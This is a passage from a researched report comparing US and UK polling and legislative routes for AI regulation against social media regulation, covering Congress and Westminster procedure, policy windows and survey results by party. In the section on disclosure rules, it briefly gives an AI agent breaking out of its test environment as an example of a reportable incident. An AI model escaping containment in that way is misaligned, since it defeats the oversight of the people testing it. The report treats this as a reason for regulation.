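# Public opinion and cross-party support for AI regulation in the US and UK, compared with social media regulation

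## What is being compared, and how do technology laws pass in Washington and Westminster?

AI regulation means the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In polls, majorities in the United States and the United Kingdom say they want it, and legislators from rival parties now sponsor bills to introduce it. Yet as of early December 2026, neither country has a general national law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, stated in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models since 2023, but it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies are not required to hand over a model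 before release or to report what went wrong afterwards.

Social media regulation is the natural precedent for AI regulation. Politicians of all parties in both countries worried about the platforms for years, but the resulting laws differ. In the US, Section 230, a provision from 1996, still shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Britain placed safety duties on platforms through the Online Safety Act of 2023. The question is whether binding regulation (duties set by law and enforced by penalties or orders) is more achievable for AI than it was for the platforms. The answer depends largely on the type of regulation and the obstacles a bill faces in each capital.

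### What "AI regulation" can mean

Child-safety rules for chatbots govern how a consumer product treats children. Such a law might require age checks, ban sexual conversations with minors, or make companies direct suicidal teenagers to help. It need not regulate how the underlying model is trained. Of all the AI proposals, these are the most similar to social media law, because the worry is nearly the same in both cases, that a child is alone with a product that is very good at holding attention.

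Disclosure and incident-reporting rules require AI developers to publish how they assess the dangers of their models and to tell a public authority about incidents, such as an AI agent breaking out of its test environment. The rules do not restrict what developers build or sell. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and weak protection for whistleblowers. These two gaps are related because a regulator without whistleblowers learns mainly what companies choose to report.

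Testing before release goes further than disclosure, but how much further depends on who runs the test and what happens after a bad result. A company that tests its own model and publishes a summary has done little more than disclose. The committee therefore lists four separate gaps: no statutory power to get access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no required safety evidence before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. A government that fixed only the first three still couldn't stop the release of a model it thought dangerous.

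Licensing reverses the default by barring a developer from releasing, or perhaps even training, a model above some threshold until a regulator approves it, as with new medicines. The regulator needs a definition of acceptable risk (the first gap the committee identified is that Britain has none) and staff able to apply it. A ban on superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability across almost all intellectual tasks, forbids development outright. Such a ban is hard to draft because it must describe a system precisely enough for a court before anyone has built one.

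As the committee points out, most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British ban on developing superintelligence would therefore bind few of the leading developers, though a British condition on selling or offering a model in the UK could still affect them. American law applies directly to many of these developers.

The committee wants a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This resembles a duty of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Such a duty sets an outcome and lets the company decide how to achieve it, so its practical effect depends on the regulator and the courts.

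These distinctions matter because people can agree on "regulation" in general and still disagree about every item above. A legislator can consistently sponsor a chatbot bill and oppose licensing. The divisions also don't follow party lines neatly. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found that Democrats in Congress were generally more open to heavy rules than Republicans, but that views varied widely within each party.

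### From bill to law in Washington

Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end must be reintroduced in the next one. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so every pending AI bill has a few weeks left.

Any member can introduce a bill, but introducing one means little by itself. The bill goes to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can handle. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which ones get attention. The most important step is the markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win, so getting one is itself a political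 fight. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September markup of the FRONTIER Act, a major AI bill.

In the House of Representatives, a bill that clears committee needs the support of the majority party's leaders, who control the agenda. They can bring it up under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Or they can have the Rules Committee set special terms for it, and then it needs only a simple majority.

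Bills face the most difficulty in the Senate. No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can filibuster by continuing to talk or threatening to. Supporters can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if three-fifths agree (usually 60 of the 100), the chamber has up to 30 more hours before the final vote, which requires only a simple majority. But opponents can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill, so supporters may need to find 60 votes twice and use days of floor time. Floor time is scarce, and leaders are reluctant to spend a week of it on a bill about AI testing.

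Most Senate business avoids this process through unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up a bill, or to pass it immediately, and if nobody objects, the chamber does so. The Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor* (2017) explains that one objection defeats the request. A senator can also place a "hold", for any reason, by privately telling the leadership that they intend to object.

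AI bills met this obstacle repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September the Republican John Kennedy failed to get unanimous consent for an AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Two weeks later Ted Cruz single-handedly stopped a bill from his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's account. Cruz also chairs the Commerce Committee, which gives him a chair's control over the bills sent there. Then a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

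These episodes do not show how many senators supported the proposals, because a single senator's objection blocks a request without a vote. Senators sometimes make such requests knowing that they will fail, to put an opponent on record.

One way round these obstacles is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, above all the defence authorisation act. Congress enacts it every year, so members add unrelated provisions to it, and Senate rules mostly do not require amendments to be relevant to the bill. The act for fiscal year 2026 included survivor benefits for firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to write limits on military AI into the act for fiscal 2027. Rules attached this way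 tend to be narrow, and negotiators can drop them late with little publicity.

States can pass their own laws while Congress debates, but a federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal to do this. If such a law imposed weaker duties than the state laws it displaced, the country would have less binding regulation than before. A count of federal laws passed can therefore overstate how much regulation has increased.

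Both chambers must agree to identical text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so Congress usually has to accommodate the president's views while drafting.

### From bill to law in Westminster

A bill can be blocked at fewer points in Britain than in the US, and the government controls the main one, the House of Commons. Ministers come from Parliament, normally command a majority in the Commons, and control its timetable. The opening words of Standing Order No. 14, quoted in The New World, give government business precedence at every sitting. Russell and Gover's *Taking Back Control* notes that MPs can complain about the weekly agenda when a minister announces it but cannot change it, and that ministers even choose the dates of the days set aside for the opposition and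 for backbenchers (MPs who hold no ministerial or party post). The Institute for Government's *Who should control the parliamentary timetable?* adds that few legislatures give the executive this much say.

The government announces its plans in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, usually about once a year. Ministers write the speech and the monarch reads it out. Including a bill signals that it will get parliamentary time, though the Institute for Government's *King's Speech* notes that ministers may introduce other bills. The speech of May 2026 came with a list of 37 bills, seven of them left over from the previous session. The Institute for Government's *Ten things we learned from the King's Speech 2026* (2026) records that Jess Phillips resigned from the government that week, citing the difficulty of getting it to legislate against online child exploitation.

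A bill must pass both Houses. The unelected House of Lords can amend it, the Commons can reject the amendments, and the text then goes back and forth in a process called ping-pong. If each House insists on its position on the same point, the whole bill falls, according to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary ping pong*. This is rare. The Hansard Society finds that the Lords usually give way after the fourth or fifth exchange, because they know that under the Parliament Acts the Commons can pass most bills without them after a delay of at least 13 months. Governments have used that power for only seven ordinary bills, by the count in the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*. At second reading, the debate on a bill's principle, the Lords also by convention do not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise.

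The Lords can still help anyone who wants AI rules that ministers have not offered. Peers can attach an amendment to a government bill on a related subject and force the Commons to vote on it. A minister who wants the bill passed quickly may concede something. But the amendment has to fall within the bill's scope, so peers must wait for a suitable bill. US senators have more freedom in what they can try to add to the defence bill.

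A backbencher or peer can also introduce a private member's bill, but few become law. Of the 2,516 introduced between 2010 and 2024, 110 passed, about 4%, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Only five of the 110 started in the Lords. The Commons normally considers these bills on just 13 Fridays a session, and an opponent can talk until time runs out unless 100 MPs vote to close the debate. A bill to create an AI regulator would also need a money resolution, because it would involve new public spending, and only the government can move one. Most private members' bills therefore serve to put pressure on ministers, who can adopt the idea later.

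Select committees, which are cross-party groups of backbenchers, peers or both, also put pressure on the government by taking evidence and publishing recommendations. The government undertakes to answer each report within two months where possible, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. It does not have to agree, and the Institute for Government's *Select committees* explains that committees lack the means even to compel reluctant witnesses. Their reports do provide evidence of agreement between parties. The committee behind *Guardrails for growth* has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had already asked for an AI bill and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

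A bill with broad support can therefore fail in Washington because one or a few people block it at some point in a long process, or in Westminster because the government prefers to spend parliamentary time on something else. If the government changes its mind, though, a British law can pass within a session.

### When a window opens

Some proposals stall for years and then suddenly advance, which procedure alone does not explain. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained this with three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after a disaster or scandal. In the policy stream, officials, academics and lobbyists develop proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, the public mood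 and pressure from organised interests. When the three meet, a policy window opens and a law can pass. The window closes when attention drifts, key people leave office, or legislators feel they have done enough.

Legislation against "upskirting", taking photographs under someone's clothes without consent, is a small British example of this pattern. In 2018 an MP introduced a private member's bill against it, but a single MP, Christopher Chope, blocked the bill by objecting. His objection caused controversy, and the government then introduced its own legislation. The problem was already clear and a bill had been drafted, so when the controversy created a political opportunity, the government could act on it.

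People often confuse this with the Overton window. Joseph Overton worked at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, and devised the concept to answer donors who wondered why they should fund an organisation that could not pass laws. According to the Mackinac Center, he answered that politicians can enact only what falls within a fairly narrow range of publicly acceptable ideas, so it was worth trying to move that range. A politician who supports ideas outside the range either shifts it through strong leadership or faces a hard re-election campaign.

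The Overton window is the range of positions a politician can safely hold, while Kingdon's window is the period when a law can pass. A proposal can stay within the Overton window for a decade without Kingdon's window opening. The Senate bills blocked in the autumn are a fair example, as Republicans and Democrats both put their names to AI bills that still did not pass.

A well-known weakness of Kingdon's model is that policy windows are much easier to identify after a law has passed, when anyone can find three streams that met. To say anything useful about AI regulation while the outcome is still open, we need signs that are visible in advance, or at least signs that could prove our expectations wrong, and three such signs are enough.

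One sign of cross-party support is that members of both parties sponsor the same measure. This is evidence only about that specific measure, so joint sponsorship of a deepfake bill doesn't show support for licensing. It is also a weak sign, because co-sponsors commit to nothing, and talk of a joint bill is weaker still. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November elections. In Britain, where sponsorship matters less, the nearest equivalents are cross-party amendments and select committee reports.

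Passing a statute is the hardest test and deserves the most weight. A clause in a defence act counts, and so does a Lords amendment that stays in the final act. What a statute requires matters as much as its existence, because a federal law that overrides state laws but imposes only weak duties could reduce regulation.

The final point of comparison is how long public attention lasts. An unfinished American bill dies with its Congress, and an unfinished British one usually dies with its session. Salience, or how much an issue matters to voters relative to other issues, therefore has to last through several attempts to pass a law, and a single poll taken in the week of an alarming incident cannot show that it does.

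## What do Americans say about AI and its regulation?

Pollsters have rarely asked Americans the same question about AI for long enough to show a trend, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes. The best series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Since 2021, Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, has asked adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026. The 2026 survey sampled 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

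Nearly all of that increase came within eight months. Concern was 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, and sampling error could explain changes that small. The share who felt more excited than concerned fell over the same months and has not recovered. It was 18% in 2021, 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2026. The 2021 survey used slightly different wording, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explaining what they were. This difference cannot explain the jump in concern, because the December 2022 survey already used the present wording.

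### How the parties changed places

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has held steady since 2023 because opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans have offset each other. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and the Republican share was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2023, the shares had risen to 46% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans, according to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI* (2025). Concern then fell among Republicans but kept rising among Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported shares of 51% for Democrats and 50% for Republicans in June 2025.

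Journalists described this as a rare consensus, but the party difference then reversed. Concern had been somewhat more common among Republicans, but a year later 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The gap is still small by American standards, and in both parties only about one person in ten is more excited than concerned.

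Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In March 2026, for example, Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. In an October Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, which offered more strongly worded answers, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". When Quinnipiac asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned.

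### Support for more regulation

People can worry about a technology without wanting it regulated, so survey questions about regulation matter more here. The clearest is in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Asked how much the government had regulated AI so far, 65% said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much.

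Among Democrats, 77% said the government had done too little, compared with 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. The Republican majority is small enough that it could be due to sampling error. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center tables show that only 7% of Republicans thought the government had done too much, while 39% were content with the present amount. The parties therefore disagree about whether to add rules or leave things as they are, and hardly anyone in either party wants fewer. Even among people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country, 43% said the government had done too little.

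When asked which level of government should take the lead on AI regulation, 52% of respondents chose the federal government over the states. This is weak evidence of support for preemption, because a person can want the federal government to lead without wanting it to override existing state laws.

Later polls found higher support. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reported that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026 and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a polling project that advises progressives on messaging. Support was six points higher than in its December 2025 survey, and because Navigator repeated the same question, this is better evidence of a rise than a comparison between different pollsters. In October, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more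 regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025) described support in the December survey as similar regardless of party, so the party gap may have widened as support rose.

Independents are the second most supportive group, after Democrats, in the Pennsylvania survey, but the least supportive in Navigator's. The Pennsylvania figure is based on only 115 independents, so this difference is not very reliable.

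Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California found the highest support in a survey of 2,980 Americans in October. Millman (2026) released the results the day before the midterm elections, in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*. The survey found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Support varied little by region, from 73% in the South to 80% in the West. The overall figure is 11 points higher than in the Pennsylvania survey from the spring. The difference may be due to seven months of news, a different panel, or this survey being made for a podcast about AI and data centres.

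Several polls asked about the speed of AI development rather than its regulation. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on a poll the news agency ran with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Associated Press said worries about AI crossed party lines. In February, 63% had said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 adults. Most Americans therefore already thought AI was moving too fast before the arguments in Congress that autumn.

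*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to managing AI's risks. Two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, which is the usual reason given for not slowing down. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in the same pollster's May 2026 survey, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% called it very urgent.

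Support is harder to interpret when a poll names an institution. The Harris Poll and HarrisX, polling for a Harvard research centre, found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Yet when Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, only 33% chose a new federal agency. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. The two results are compatible because many voters would accept an agency, especially one described as bipartisan, even if they would prefer another regulator.

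These are the main results from 2026:

| Poll | Date | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Navigator Research | October | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
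| University of Southern California, from Millman | October | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| Pew Research Center | February | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| AP-NORC, from Associated Press | October | AI is developing too fast | 64% | – | – |
| Harvard-Harris, from MediaPost | October | Want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI | 74% | – | – |
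| Fox News, from Balara | May | Extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation | 77% | – | – |
| Quinnipiac, from Roser | September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | – | – |

Three surveys asked how much AI should be regulated and reported the answers by party. In all three, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans wanted more regulation, with a gap of 13 to 24 points between the parties. None of the questions named a particular rule, such as licensing or testing before release, so the results don't show majority support for any of the bills in Congress.

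### Confidence in the government

Many people who want the government to do more also doubt that it can do the job well. In February 2026, 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that, over the same period, the share lacking confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

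The most likely explanation is the change of president. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the 2024 survey, and Donald Trump, a Republican, during the 2026 one. If people had just learned more about how hard AI is to regulate, both parties should have moved in the same direction. The timing also fits, because Republicans were already more trusting than Democrats in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. That month, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union. This survey asked a different question, so its percentages cannot be compared directly with those from 2024 and 2026.

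Democrats may also be reacting to policy as well as to the president's party. The Trump administration reversed earlier federal oversight of AI and favoured deregulation, as The Washington Times (2026) noted in a report on the Axios Harris poll of company reputations. In that poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Confidence in the companies changed along with confidence in the government. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats doubted that US companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years later, the figures were 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center.

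These surveys cannot separate party loyalty from disapproval of a policy, because both would produce similar numbers. Loyalty certainly plays some part. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, though this was the narrowest gap of the eight policy areas it tested.

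People can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to do so. Democrats are the group most likely to say the government has done too little, and also the most likely to doubt its ability. Distrust of the current administration may lead them to prefer a statute with fixed duties, or an independent regulator, over broad powers for officials the president appoints. Republicans could come to the same view under a Democratic president. Early in the year, 63% of voters overall lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to a Fox News poll described in *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026).

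### What people fear

Job losses are the most widely expected harm. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and 5% thought it would lead to more. The share expecting fewer jobs had risen from 64% in 2024, with the largest increase among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

Americans are less worried about AI's effect on their own jobs than about its effect on jobs nationally. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey reported by Konduparty in June, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Among people with jobs, 41% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they were worried about losing their job or some of their hours. Democrats and Republicans differ more on these questions than on concern about AI in general. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans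 were worried about their household. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of Democrats with jobs and 32% of Republicans with jobs were worried about their own work. Worry also varies with income. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes.

Loss of control is harder to rank. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, but the question asked about that danger alone. Navigator Research asked people to choose their top two concerns from a list, and 44% chose safety and security, more than any other option. But this option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so some people may have chosen it because of scams rather than loss of control.

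The same list makes it difficult to isolate concern about misinformation or the effects on children, because one option, chosen by 35%, combined fake content, dependence on AI and students who fail to develop skills. Another 35% chose the economic option, which covered job losses and a possible crash. Mothers were more anxious than hopeful about AI (46% to 21%), while fathers were more hopeful than anxious (37% to 29%). Mothers' answers were almost identical to those of women in general (45% to 21%), so the difference seems to come more from sex than from having children. Privacy is easier to measure because Pew Research Center asked about it separately. It found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected AI to make it more secure.

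Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, have made it a local issue. In the Pennsylvania survey, 49% opposed new ones in their area and 21% supported them. But in a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% were in support and 28% were opposed. Support in that poll fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Much of the opposition may therefore be about electricity prices, which a law on frontier models would not address. In the Californian survey, 78% said the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, slightly more than the share who said this about AI itself.

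Democrats and Republicans both worry about AI, but they differ most over how serious its dangers are. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. That 24-point gap between the parties is much wider than the seven-point gap on whether AI in daily life is more concerning than exciting.

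People aged 65 and over are the most concerned about AI in daily life, at 59%, but younger adults expect worse consequences in the future. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center tables from the spring, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. In May, 60% of adults under 30 also told YouGov that they worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on.

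People who use AI often are much more positive about it, but their views on regulation are similar to other people's. In Navigator Research's polling, frequent users were more hopeful than anxious, by 40% to 26%, while people who seldom or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful, by 58% to 11%. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, only four points below the public as a whole. In the Californian survey, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little, compared with 76% of people who did not use AI. The share was highest, at 84%, among people who used it less than once a month.

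Support for regulating AI has not fallen as more Americans have started using it, and in Navigator's series of polls it has risen. About half of adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, although Pew Research Center changed the question slightly between the two surveys.

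## What do Britons say about AI and its regulation?

More Britons are using AI, but fewer think it is doing good. The clearest evidence that opinion has worsened comes from Ipsos (2026), released on 11 September. Only 35% of British adults thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, down seven points from 2025, while 49% disagreed, up eight points. Britain was the third least positive country in the survey. Since 1997, Ipsos has also asked people whether they agree with the statement "I fear that technological progress is destroying our lives". In 2026, 62% agreed, the highest share so far and about double that in 2013. The statement doesn't mention AI, so smartphones and social media may explain part of the rise.

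Britons seemed more hopeful two years earlier. In July 2024, they were more likely than not to think AI would improve things for themselves, the economy and society, according to a survey of over 2,000 adults described in ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024). Even then, two-thirds thought AI was likely to increase unemployment. The questions differed from those Ipsos asked, so the two surveys don't measure how far opinion has moved. In September 2026, after a series of warnings about AI's dangers, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing. By early October, three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026).

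Use of AI grew quickly over the same period. In 2025, Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister. Half had used AI tools in the past year and 26% used them weekly, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust*. By October 2026, half of Britons used AI weekly, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

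The Tony Blair Institute's survey found that regular users were more trusting and optimistic about AI, but they were also younger, richer and more often male, and these groups may have liked AI before they used it. Opinion may therefore not improve as more people try AI, and Ipsos found that approval fell while use rose. In July 2026, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reported that 42% deliberately limited how much they used AI, largely because of concerns about privacy and security.

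### Support for rules

Most Britons want AI companies regulated, even when the question includes a drawback. In April 2026, the polling firm Opinium asked 2,000 people aged 16 and over to choose between two statements for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Two-thirds (66%) chose close regulation to minimise unintended harm, even if it slowed innovation, while 13% chose letting companies develop AI as fast as possible, even if that risked harm, and 21% didn't know. Opinium also asked 506 senior managers, and the same share (66%) chose close regulation, but more of them (29%) chose the fastest possible development because very few were undecided.

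Other surveys found more support, but their questions were easier to agree with. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reported that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. Neither option clearly suits someone who thinks existing laws are good enough. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) described a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society and where Parker is an associate director. In that poll, 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they had proved them safe, even if this slowed things down. People find it easier to agree with a single cautious statement than to choose it over an attractive alternative. The 66% from King's College London is therefore the safest estimate of general support for regulation.

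The Ada Lovelace Institute's poll is more useful on specific powers, which the main American surveys did not cover. In it, 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of AI tools found to cause harm. Both powers would help fill gaps on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list. But the poll covered AI tools in general, and stopping a tool that has already caused harm is easy to support. The public might be less united on blocking a frontier model before release, which would be a harder decision because the harm is only a prediction.

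| Survey | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | April 2026 | 2,000 | Close regulation even if slower, or freedom to develop AI fast? | 66% regulation, 13% freedom |
| Stone | December 2025 | 2,911 | Stronger laws or voluntary industry guidelines? | 85% laws, 10% guidelines |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, from Parker | Late 2025 | 1,928 | No rollout until proved safe, even if slower | 89% agree |
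| Ada Lovelace Institute, from Parker | Late 2025 | 1,928 | Mandatory safety testing | 82% support |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, from Parker | Late 2025 | 1,928 | Keeping up with other countries matters, even with lighter rules | 38% agree |

It is difficult to tell whether support for regulation has risen, because the best evidence is about what would make people more comfortable with AI. It comes from a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, have run twice. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in the first survey, before the release of ChatGPT, to 72% of 3,513 respondents in the second, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence* describes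 the 72% as support for laws regulating AI, but that figure could leave out people who are already comfortable with AI and still want a law, and include people who find laws reassuring but don't think a new one is worth its drawbacks.

Only the 62% and the 72% come from the same question, and the 72% predates 2026, but Stone treats both figures and his own 85% as one rising trend. British pollsters repeat some questions about AI, but none of these surveys has asked about support for binding rules in the same words over several years. Questions about the most serious risks also vary. In December 2025 YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI could threaten humanity. On 10 September 2026 it asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, and two weeks later it asked how confident people were that AI companies could stop their models from being used to hack confidential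 data. Answers to the two later questions cannot show whether the concern measured in December has grown.

### Where the parties divide

The clearest published split by party is over a tax on work done by AI instead of people. YouGov found that 47% of Britons supported such a tax and 20% opposed it. Support was 55% to 58% among people who voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last general election. Among Conservative voters, 38% supported it and 27% opposed it. Voters for Reform UK, the right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage, were almost evenly divided, with 34% in favour and 31% against.

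The gap of more than 20 points between voters on the left and Reform voters is about as wide as the widest American party gap on regulation. But people on the right often dislike new taxes of any kind, so the answers may reflect views on taxation more than views on AI. A voter could reject the tax and still want safety testing. Support may also depend on how the money would be spent. When King's College London asked about funding retraining with a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, 53% of the public supported it and 21% preferred no extra taxes.

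Stone tested several ways of presenting AI regulation. Most Reform voters preferred a message about reining in billionaires' power over technology to a pro-business alternative, and it was the only message he tested that appealed to both Green and Reform voters. This suggests that a campaign for AI rules could win support from both groups, but preferring one message to another is weaker evidence of that support than backing a bill.

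Stone also connects AI to the fall in Labour's support. In his survey, only about 44% of 2024 Labour voters said they would vote Labour again, and those leaving were much more worried about AI than those staying. Those leaving who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, and those who did not tended to move to Reform. He concludes that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map", though he adds that it is not the only cause. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the survey measured voting intentions and worries at the same time and so cannot show that worry about AI made anyone change party. People who have lost faith in a government may be gloomier about many things, including AI. Stone's organisation, Diffusion, paid for the work with philanthropic money and wrote the study partly to advise campaigners, which is another reason to separate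 its data from its electoral claims.

Party is also a rough guide to people's underlying values. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes survey, placed people on an economic left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian scale, which measures how much weight they give to personal freedom over order and discipline. Positions on both scales shape attitudes to AI and its regulation, so two voters for the same party can want different rules, especially on questions about the police or the benefits system.

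### Little trust in the government

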